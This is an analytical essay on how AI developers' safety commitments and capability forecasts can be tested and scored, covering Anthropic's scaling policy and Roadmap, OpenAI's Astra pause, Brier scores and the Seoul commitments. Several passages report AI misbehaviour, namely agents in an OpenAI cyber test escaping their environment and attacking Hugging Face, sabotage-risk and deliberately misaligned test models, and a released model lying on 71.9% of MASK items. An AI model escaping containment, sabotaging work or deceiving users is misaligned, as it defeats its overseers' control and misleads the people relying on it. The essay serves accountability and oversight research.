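Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on a sixfold buffer for early warning. Its tests were supposed to detect that a model was approaching a dangerous ability while Anthropic could still scale up training about six times before the model reached it. This scale is measured in effective compute, which combines the processing power used in training with improvements in method. How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's current policy uses growth of nine times a year as an example, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If AI doubled the pace of progress, which is when Anthropic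 would most need the warning, growth in the same example would be 81 times a year and the buffer would last about five months.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer, and had used observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

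Anthropic listed the episode among the cases where it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, so it was a breach. But it happened because the company had wrongly forecast that it would be able to measure the buffer it had committed to. Its new policy asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's test results. This reflected more accurately what the tests could do, but it left outsiders without a figure to check.

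A second commitment ended five months later, in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into these numbered levels. To keep the promise, the company needed to understand the next set of dangers well enough to write tests one level ahead. It explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels, so the rule would add needless complexity. It committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

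In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, and under the old rule the ASL-4 tests would have been due at about that time. The timing suggests the tests may not have been ready, although Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention this. Its stated reason has some merit, and the same revision added a new threshold for weapons development and split the one for AI research in two. But a threshold only describes a danger, and the company still needs a test to detect it. The replacement commitment requires Anthropic to look at its list again, which it could do without writing any new tests.

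Since then, tests have become less decisive for the most capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had already committed to do so for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

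Developers can deal with this uncertainty by acting when they can no longer rule a capability out. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on this basis. According to Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Requiring a safeguard as soon as tests can no longer rule out a capability is safer, but it brings the deadline forward. In the example above, suppose this happens six months before the capability arrives. The safeguard then has to be ready in 12 months on average instead of 18, and unless the developer starts work on it earlier, the chance that it is late rises from 38% to 62%.

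### Pressure on the decision

A duty to stop gives a company a reason to conclude that no model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic in February 2026, when the company dropped its general duty to pause. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or restrictions with a similar effect.

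Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he didn't think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

Karnofsky was defending the removal of the duty, and his account helps that case. It still deserves weight, because he was publicly making an awkward admission that his company's safety judgements were under strain. His account also fits Anthropic's remark about subjective assessments, since pressure can sway a judgement that could reasonably go either way much more easily than it can change a clear test result.

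The pressure he described affected both of the forecasts in an if-then commitment. A company that will have to stop if its safeguard is late has a reason to give an optimistic date for the safeguard and to expect the capability later than the evidence suggests. The duty to stop can also make the safeguard forecast come true, because it gives the company a strong incentive to finish the work. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters much harder to get around than they would otherwise have been. That goal was ambitious but achievable. When staff think a safeguard is out of reach, the incentive to build it is weak, but the incentive to avoid declaring that the threshold has been crossed remains.

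### Anthropic's expectation for early 2027

Anthropic's Roadmap contains the most important current example of a safeguard forecast without a general duty to stop. Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have accomplished most of its Roadmap goals "by that point". It singles out fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. The goals include:

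- completing significant security research projects
- developing world-class internal red-teaming and automated investigation of attacks
- publishing and advocating a roadmap for policymakers
- achieving an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development
- consistently carrying out alignment audits and other measures to uphold Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave

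Anthropic had finished some of this work by October 2026, but not the monitoring system or the automated investigations, which it aimed to finish by 1 January 2027.

Anthropic's larger goal of hardening its internal systems against theft and tampering has a target date of 1 July 2027, several months after the earliest date it gives for the capability. The Roadmap is still consistent, because Anthropic expects to have met only "most" of the goals by then and calls the capability plausible, rather than expected, in early 2027. But a reader who sees only the general expectation could easily miss that one of the main security goals may be met too late.

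Anthropic gives no probabilities, so any estimate of this risk depends on assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the capability arrives before the start of 2027. With the six-month standard deviation used earlier, the average arrival date would be in late August 2027. If the security work finishes on 1 July 2027 on average, with a standard deviation of eight months, there is about a 43% chance that it finishes after the capability arrives. These assumptions could easily be wrong, but under most reasonable ones, a plan with an average lead of less than two months has a substantial chance of failing.

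The phrase "by that point" is also ambiguous. It could mean early 2027 or whenever the capability arrives. On the second reading, slow progress in AI would give Anthropic more time. If the capability arrived in 2029, the company could finish its goals in 2028 and its forecast would still be correct.

The definition of the capability has changed too. Anthropic revised the corresponding threshold in its policy in April 2026 and again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count a case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because progress would then continue at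 its old rate. Anthropic has admitted that the threshold is hard to define.

This clarification makes the threshold harder to reach, so it is more likely that the safeguards will be in place first. There is little reason to suspect that Anthropic made the change for that purpose. It had already dropped the general duty to pause, so declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would have had fewer consequences for the company. Still, anyone who later judges the forecast will have to say which definition they are using.

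If a model reaches the threshold in February 2027 and the monitoring system is unfinished, Anthropic will have to stop only if one of its two duties to delay applies. The duty for a company in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have such a model. Kahn reported that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 13 months later. The policy doesn't define "soon", so Anthropic would have to decide whether 13 months counts. It might choose to stop anyway, as it did with general releases in November 2026, but that would be a new decision under competitive pressure.

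### OpenAI's threshold decision in 2026

OpenAI had to apply its duty to stop to a real model in August 2026. That duty ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is a weaker condition than having built them, because a company can describe a safeguard long before it works. But OpenAI also required additional safeguards during development, both for models that had reached the capability level and for models it forecast would reach it. Because a forecast can trigger this second requirement, the company has a reason to prepare early.

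OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. AI agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra played no part in the attack. OpenAI immediately paused frontier model runs on its research computers if the runs could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

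On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

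On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, although the company continued training on a smaller scale. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical finding and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement.

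It is debatable whether OpenAI did what its framework required. A strict reader could object that the company never halted Astra's development as a whole. It paused only the work that failed its new controls, even though in mid-August it was still defining and introducing some of its security requirements. In OpenAI's defence, the instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI only concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it. By then the company had described detailed safeguards against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

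The defence fits the wording somewhat better, so there was no clear breach. But it depends on the 25 days OpenAI took to go from being unable to rule out the capability to confirming it, and development partly continued during that time. OpenAI would have removed the doubt by publishing the Critical standard in its framework beforehand, as it had led readers to expect. It had evidently not done so by 1 September, because its announcement that day still linked to the April 2025 framework update. Almost all the detail about what OpenAI paused also comes from the company itself.

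The threshold was also only one cause of the slowdown. OpenAI described the two-week training pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack, and the extra restrictions on Astra followed the finding about its capabilities. The company might have imposed many of the same controls after the attack even without a written commitment. Still, the framework gave it a reason, set out in advance, to act while the evidence was uncertain, and OpenAI did act before it had confirmed the capability.

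OpenAI's decision is also evidence against the idea that a duty to stop will always keep a company from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. But the burden on OpenAI was likely far smaller than the one Karnofsky feared at Anthropic. OpenAI could decide for itself which safeguards were sufficient, and it put them in place within weeks, whereas Anthropic's old policy seemed to demand protection that might have taken years. A company is much more likely to decide honestly whether a model has crossed a threshold when it can see a way to satisfy the duty that follows.

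The same duty to halt applies to AI that improves itself, which is a harder case for OpenAI. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and can keep up that pace for several months. The automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would be a large step towards this level, though it might not reach it.

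OpenAI has therefore published a target date for something close to the capability, but it has no matching date for the safeguards. Kahn reported that the company acknowledges it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement by aligned AI. If March 2028 were the average date for the Critical capability, and the uncertainties were as large as in the earlier example, OpenAI would need to plan to finish its safeguards by about February 2027 to keep the risk of the capability arriving first to 10%.

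## Testing and scoring a forecast

OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher has a date but no agreed test, so people could look at the same system in April 2028 and disagree about whether the company had met the target. Many forecasts in safety plans have this problem. An outside reader can fill in the missing parts before anyone knows the outcome.

Take the goal of automating investigations of misuse, which Anthropic wants to reach by 1 January 2027 with "minimal or no human involvement". The work will start with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. A reader who wanted to test whether Anthropic will succeed could take six steps:

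| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| State the claim | Anthropic has a working system that investigates possible cyberattacks on at least one product |
| Fix a date or capability level | 1 January 2027, with a week's grace |
| Write the resolution criterion | Anthropic's figures show that the system completed at least 80% of its investigations without a person stepping in |
| Record a probability | 60% |
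| Name who decides | Two people outside Anthropic, judging separately, and a third if they disagree |
| Score the result | 0.16 if the forecast comes true, 0.36 if it doesn't |

The 80% and the 60% are only examples. Another reader could just as reasonably take "minimal" involvement to mean that 95% of investigations happen without a person. The resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true, works only if the reader fixes it in advance.

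The criterion should also cover cases where the developer publishes no figures. Anthropic might build the system but withhold the figures, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Counting this as failure gives the developer a reason to publish, but it makes secrecy look like bad forecasting. It is usually better to mark such forecasts as unresolved and report how many there were.

Developers currently judge most of these outcomes themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to grading its progress openly and discussing missed Roadmap goals in its Risk Reports. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not results, so nobody outside the company is required to check the grades.

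A judge may also need to reopen a result. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that month, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A judge who checked during those months could have marked a forecast that the protections would hold as correct in good faith.

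### How the Brier score works

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 60% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 on that forecast. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

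Forecasters can expect their best score by announcing the probability they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability p but announces q, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The announcement affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. A developer that believes it has a 70% chance of finishing a safeguard but announces 95% should therefore expect a worse score than if it had announced 70%.

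However, the score doesn't measure how ambitious the goals are. A developer could publish only easy goals, give each a probability of 99%, and score close to zero. Anyone comparing developers also has to consider how hard their goals were. Mowshowitz complained that even the ambitious goals in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy didn't seem ambitious.

### Dates and capability levels

If a developer forecasts that a safeguard will be ready "before models can automate our research," the deadline depends on when someone decides that a model has reached that capability level. Unlike a calendar date, this deadline can shift with how the capability is measured.

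Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold for automated research at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In his review of the policy, Mowshowitz reported two estimates of how much AI was already speeding up progress, about 9% from Claude Opus 4.6 and about 30% from GPT-5.4 Pro. He thought the true figure was higher. If the speed-up doubles every six months, it will reach the 100% threshold in about 21 months starting from 9%, or about 10 months starting from 30%. The choice of estimate therefore changes the forecast date by more than ten months for the same models.

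The definition can make an even bigger difference. Readers of version 3.0 couldn't be sure whether the doubling applied to AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of how Anthropic assessed its Claude Mythos Preview model, explains that a fourfold gain in productivity does not double the pace of progress, because extra work brings diminishing returns. If a model gave researchers such a gain before the safeguards were finished, the forecast would be false if the doubling applied to productivity. If it applied to progress, the forecast would still be open, because the model would not have reached the threshold.

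A doubling also needs a baseline. Version 3.4 uses both the rate of progress Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. If the expected rate is sixfold growth in effective compute per year and the fastest past rate was ninefold, a doubling would mean 36-fold growth per year on the first baseline and 81-fold on the second. The policy requires a model to pass both thresholds.

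Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people, which is a small sample for such an important judgement. As of August, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

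Another test measures whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, an unreleased model. A reader can't derive a deadline from these scores without knowing which score would count as full substitution.

Forecasts with dates are therefore easier to score, but a developer can meet a date and still be too late. This would happen if Anthropic finished its monitoring on 1 January 2027 but a model had crossed the threshold in November 2026. A good forecast includes both a date and a capability level, and the forecaster records the level's current definition, test and pass mark. The forecast also needs an end date, such as the end of 2030, after which it lapses if no model has reached the level. The EU's code of practice calls for a related forecast of when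 developers' models will reach the next tier of risk.

### Anthropic's Roadmap goals

Anthropic's Roadmap is the best material so far for practice at scoring forecasts. Its targets are public goals, but Anthropic also stated how confident it was of meeting several of them, and a statement such as "We are highly confident that we will complete this report" is a forecast. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed, changed or retired, gives the original wording next to the outcome.

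The table shows the goals from February 2026 that have an outcome. Anthropic stated different levels of confidence for different parts of its alignment goal, so the table splits that goal into three. System cards are the reports the company publishes with its models, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

| Goal or component | Stated confidence | Target date | Outcome |
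|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Finish an internal report on data retention | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Alignment assessments, apart from interpretability | High | 1 October 2026 | Done, but with less red-teaming than intended |
| Interpretability in those assessments | Moderate | 1 October 2026 | Evidence from it in all recent system cards |
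| Oversight of training data, with an up-to-date public constitution | Moderate | 1 October 2026 | Constitution up to date; oversight no longer routine |
| Internal red-teaming that matches the bug bounties | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |
| Policy proposals | None stated | 1 July 2026 | Framework dated June 2026 |

The red-teaming result is the best documented. In February Anthropic said it would judge success by whether its own method produced more substantial findings, in aggregate, than all its bug bounty participants. It later compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months.

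The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological ones. Anthropic also made the judgement itself, though it has promised a fuller account. Even so, the result was so one-sided that the goal should count as met. It counts as one successful forecast, not 24, because the comparisons all tested the same system.

The data-retention forecast was much easier to fulfill. Anthropic only had to finish a report that outsiders would not see, and then either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It decided against a new goal because it was already starting a major project on the subject. The forecast was correct, but readers can't tell from that whether data retention became safer.

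Anthropic stated no confidence level for its goal of making policy proposals, so the goal can't be given a Brier score. Anthropic considers the goal met by its Advanced AI Framework (2026), which sets out what governments should do about the most serious risks. The document is dated June, but Anthropic didn't log the goal as complete until 8 July.

### Goals that moved

In April Anthropic replaced its first security goal with two more detailed ones, again without saying how confident it was of meeting them. One was to complete the first phase of a prototype showing how its work would run under extreme security. The target date for that phase moved from 15 May to 30 September, so a reader has to decide which date to score the forecast against.

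The fairest method is to treat the two dates as separate forecasts. Anthropic says it broadly met the second, but the first still counts as a miss, even though Anthropic announced the change ten days early. Forecasting tournaments often give some credit for early warning by averaging the score over every day that a question is open. Suppose Anthropic had given the May date a 65% chance when it set the goal on 2 April, and 0% from 5 May, when it moved the date. Its score would have been 0.42 for the first 33 days and 0 for the last 10, which averages to 0.32.

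The other goal was to build a prototype by 30 September for proving which model had produced a given output. Anthropic reported that it had built one and that it runs on the company's live systems. It replaced the name "provable inference" with the broader "inference verification" because it now thinks there are several ways to reach the same aim. This makes the goal slightly harder to judge, but outsiders can examine a post about progress on the technique, which is listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

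The Roadmap also gave the wrong deadline for the first phase of the security prototype. In July, Anthropic corrected it from 15 September to 30 September. Readers who plan to score a forecast should save a dated copy of its wording.

### Two scores for the same forecasts

To calculate a Brier score for the six forecasts with stated confidence, a reader has to convert the confidence levels into probabilities. The figures used here, 90% for "high" and 65% for "moderate", are the author's own, and Anthropic has published no equivalents.

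All six forecasts came true on a lenient reading, but on a strict reading the forecasts about oversight of training data and about alignment assessments without interpretability failed.

| Component | Probability | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security projects begun | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Data-retention report | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Assessments without interpretability | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
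| Interpretability in assessments | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Oversight of training data | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| Red-teaming | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Brier score (average) | | 0.066 | 0.250 |

The first score is very good. The second is the same as Anthropic would have got by saying 50% every time.

Switching from the lenient reading to the strict one worsens the company's score by 0.183, almost three times the 0.066 it could have gained on the lenient reading with perfect foresight. When a forecast with probability p changes from a success to a failure, its score rises by p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1. That is 0.8 for a 90% forecast and 0.3 for a 65% one, so a vague criterion affects the score most when the forecaster is most confident.

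The probabilities assigned to "high" and "moderate" matter less than the choice between lenient and strict scoring. If they were 80% and 55%, the lenient score would be 0.121 and the strict score 0.238. At 95% and 75%, the scores would be 0.033 and 0.266. Every lenient score in that range is far better than every strict one.

The assessments could reasonably be scored either way. Anthropic assessed the alignment of its models, published the results, and tested its methods on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. But it had said it would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments for alignment. In February it thought its earlier exercises were too limited to be thorough, and in October it admitted it had done less than it intended, so this component probably failed by Anthropic's own standard.

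The forecast about oversight of training data is harder to score. Anthropic checked a representative sample of the data against Claude's constitution, as it said it would. It then stopped doing so routinely because the check had found nothing that its other reviews weren't already catching. A later repeat also found nothing. The forecast came true if it meant that Anthropic would set up and run the process, but not if it meant that a systematic process would be in operation on 1 October. The first reading is somewhat better, since the company ran the check and had a sensible reason for stopping.

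Counting only the assessments as a failure gives a score of 0.200, which is mediocre. Readers could reasonably disagree about either component, and Anthropic could have prevented most of the disagreement by splitting each one into separate forecasts. The assessment forecast combined several conditions, including continued testing, coverage of internal models, thorough red-teaming and publication. If four independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 81%. Giving each condition its own probability would have shown where Anthropic was less sure, and falling short on one would not have decided the whole result.

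Small details in the criterion can affect the score just as much. Anthropic was due to begin its security projects by 1 April, and it recorded that it had done so "by April 2nd". No reasonable person would call this a bad forecast. But a reader who allowed no grace period and concluded that the work began a day late would have to count another failure, which would raise the strict score from 0.250 to 0.383.

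### How much six results can show

Even if everyone agreed on the outcomes, six forecasts would show little about how well Anthropic predicts its own work. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 90% of their 90% forecasts come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes four 90% forecasts, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all come true, a 29% chance of exactly one miss, and about a 5% chance of two or more. A reader could begin to suspect overconfidence after two misses, but not after one.

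The test is also bad at catching overconfident forecasters. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time has a 65% chance of missing fewer than two in four. Twenty forecasts make a much better test. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss five or more of them only 4% of the time, compared with 76% for the overconfident one. Anthropic had three high-confidence forecasts come due in a little over seven months, so at that rate it would need about four years to reach twenty.

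The same limits apply to the two Brier scores. A well-calibrated forecaster with Anthropic's six probabilities would score 0.159 on average. They would have about a 20% chance of getting all six forecasts right and scoring 0.066, and about a 20% chance of scoring 0.250 or worse. Neither result would be good evidence of poor calibration.

These calculations assume that the forecasts are independent. Anthropic's six forecasts are probably related, so their results provide less information than six independent results would. The company sets the budgets for all the work they cover, and in May it delayed one security project to speed up other security work.

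Timing can also bias an early score. The red-teaming goal was not due until 1 January 2027, but Anthropic could complete it early. A goal can hardly fail early unless the developer gives up, so a score taken before the deadline tends to include successes and leave out later failures. Two other goals with the same deadline were still open in October. Leaving out red-teaming would change the two scores only slightly, to 0.055 and 0.275, but it would be fairer to score all the goals with the same deadline together, once they are due.

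### OpenAI's research intern

In late October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's internal goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026. Kellogg's *automated research* (2025) reproduces his post on X, in which he also said that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used for AI) and that OpenAI might "totally fail". Altman had put the forecast slightly differently on a livestream, calling it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by then (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

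The announcement combined a public goal with a weak forecast, and later coverage blurred the difference. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) said Altman had predicted the intern. A forecast of "plausible" can't be usefully scored, because it could mean 30% or 60%. A success would score 0.49 at 30% and 0.16 at 60%, and a failure would have been consistent with either.

Neither of Altman's statements explained what an intern had to be able to do. By March 2026, Heaven (2026) had provided at least part of a definition in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describing a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

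On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The requirement of a few days had been public for six months, so OpenAI did not invent it to fit the result. Allowing human direction also seems fair, since interns usually get it. But the announcement gave no number of GPUs, and the definition included no success rate and no limit on how often a person could help.

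OpenAI published a lot of evidence about how its researchers use AI. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. eWeek pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Computing power had also grown, which could explain some of the extra experiments.

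The agents' success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the published rates are too high if agents failed at those tasks more often than at the rest.

OpenAI also disclosed that agents had needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that it estimated would take a person four to eight hours. Kahn mistakenly reported these hours as the time the agents took. These tasks would take a person at most one working day, but the definition requires tasks of a few days. OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably needed more help with longer tasks.

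OpenAI probably met the target as it defined it. The definition can be met by agents that complete some multi-day tasks with occasional help, and nothing in the evidence suggests that OpenAI's agents can't do this. On a stricter reading, where an intern has to finish most such tasks without someone having to step in, OpenAI hasn't shown that it succeeded. The definition allows both readings, and OpenAI itself set the target, chose the definition, made the measurements and announced the result.

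OpenAI still has time to set a better criterion for the automated researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less help from people. A usable criterion might require OpenAI to register ten research projects before 31 March 2028. In at least five, the system would have to choose the question, run the experiments and write up the result without a person correcting its work. Three outside researchers with access to the full records would then judge whether each result was sound and new. OpenAI might prefer other numbers, but it would have to choose them before the projects began.

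### Interpretability by 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also made a separate forecast, writing that he would bet strongly that interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. That forecast is not due until the 2030s, whether or not Anthropic meets its 2027 goal.

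The nearer aim is hard to score as worded. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Most model problems" is even harder to score, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to compare with the ones researchers find.

Researchers could avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves. One team would train 20 models with hidden flaws, such as a tendency to deceive users about one subject, and 20 similar models without them. A second team would examine all 40 using interpretability. It might pass if it identified at least 16 of the flaws and wrongly flagged no more than two of the clean models. Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones, so a pass would be weaker evidence than it looked. A failure would be quite strong evidence that the aim had not yet been achieved.

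The published evidence falls some way short of such a test. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. This is progress, especially as Anthropic had been only moderately confident in February and had warned that the work might take longer than its model release schedule allowed. But the October update gave no detection rate, so it does not show that interpretability detects most problems.

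Other evidence suggests that Anthropic had not reached the aim by the summer. Its August Risk Report lists as a limitation that some forms of misalignment appear only in certain contexts and may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. A company that could reliably detect most problems might still include this warning, but it would probably also publish the supporting results. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, has a section on solving the technical problems of AI safety, so next year's edition would be a natural place to publish a detection rate.

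As of early December 2026, Anthropic has not met the aim, but the deadline has not passed. If the deadline is 1 January 2027, the company will very likely miss it. If it is the end of 2027, the company has almost 13 months left, which is enough time to run a test with planted flaws and publish the result.

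## Checking a commitment from outside

Readers can score Anthropic's forecasts about its own work because Anthropic publishes what happened. They need the same kind of evidence to check a commitment, but a developer that has broken one has a reason to keep quiet. An outside reader can still get quite far in five steps:

1. Identify the act, who has to do it, the deadline and any exceptions.
2. Work out what trace a breach would leave in public.
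3. Search for that trace.
4. Ask the developer.
5. Record "kept", "broken" or "cannot tell", with the evidence and the date.

Some disputes are about what a commitment requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Gallagher argued that under the Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that can also work on their own for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and another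 commentator, Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework required, so more searching wouldn't have settled the argument. A reader can instead record a verdict for each interpretation. OpenAI broke the commitment under the critics' interpretation, but nobody can tell whether it did under OpenAI's, because OpenAI can't reliably measure the ability that would trigger the requirement.

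The second step determines how much a reader learns from finding no sign of a breach. Suppose a reader starts out 90% confident that a developer kept a commitment, then searches and finds no such sign. If 80% of such breaches would come to light, the reader's confidence should rise to about 98%, but if only 5% would, it should rise only to 90.5%. "Kept" is a fair verdict in the first case, but in the second the reader should record "cannot tell" because the search added almost no information.

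It helps to ask the developer for something narrow, such as the date of a test or the name of an outsider who can confirm it. A company doesn't break a commitment by not answering, but its silence is worth noting.

### The Seoul deadline

Commitments to publish something by a certain date are the easiest to check. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. Among other things, they agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. Anyone could see if a company failed to publish the document or left out the part about thresholds.

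In a published draft dated 10 February, Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) wrote that it intended to choose its tests and set its thresholds for malicious use "in a future version". *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that the company then missed its own 10 May deadline for a final version. The fuller framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, a little over six months after the summit opened.

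xAI broke the commitment in February, because thresholds were central to what the companies had agreed to set out, and xAI said only that they would follow later. It did publish something on time, and the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve, but neither makes up for the missing thresholds. xAI published a fuller framework in August.

How many companies complied depends on the standard. The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component. That standard is strict, because a company could publish a framework on time and still not meet it if the framework left out one component. The Midas Project gave six of the companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

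A more lenient test is whether a company has published a framework at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Ten of them were original signatories. The six original signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

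The one possible exception is a company without a "frontier" model. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so such a company might argue that it had no risks to write a framework about. This is a weak excuse for a company that signed up to publish by a certain date, but it is still worth recording next to the verdict.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

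In August, xAI also set itself a limit that outsiders could check. Its new framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI models lie. The rule, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, makes no exception for particular kinds of model. xAI's next model was for writing software. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, six days after the framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

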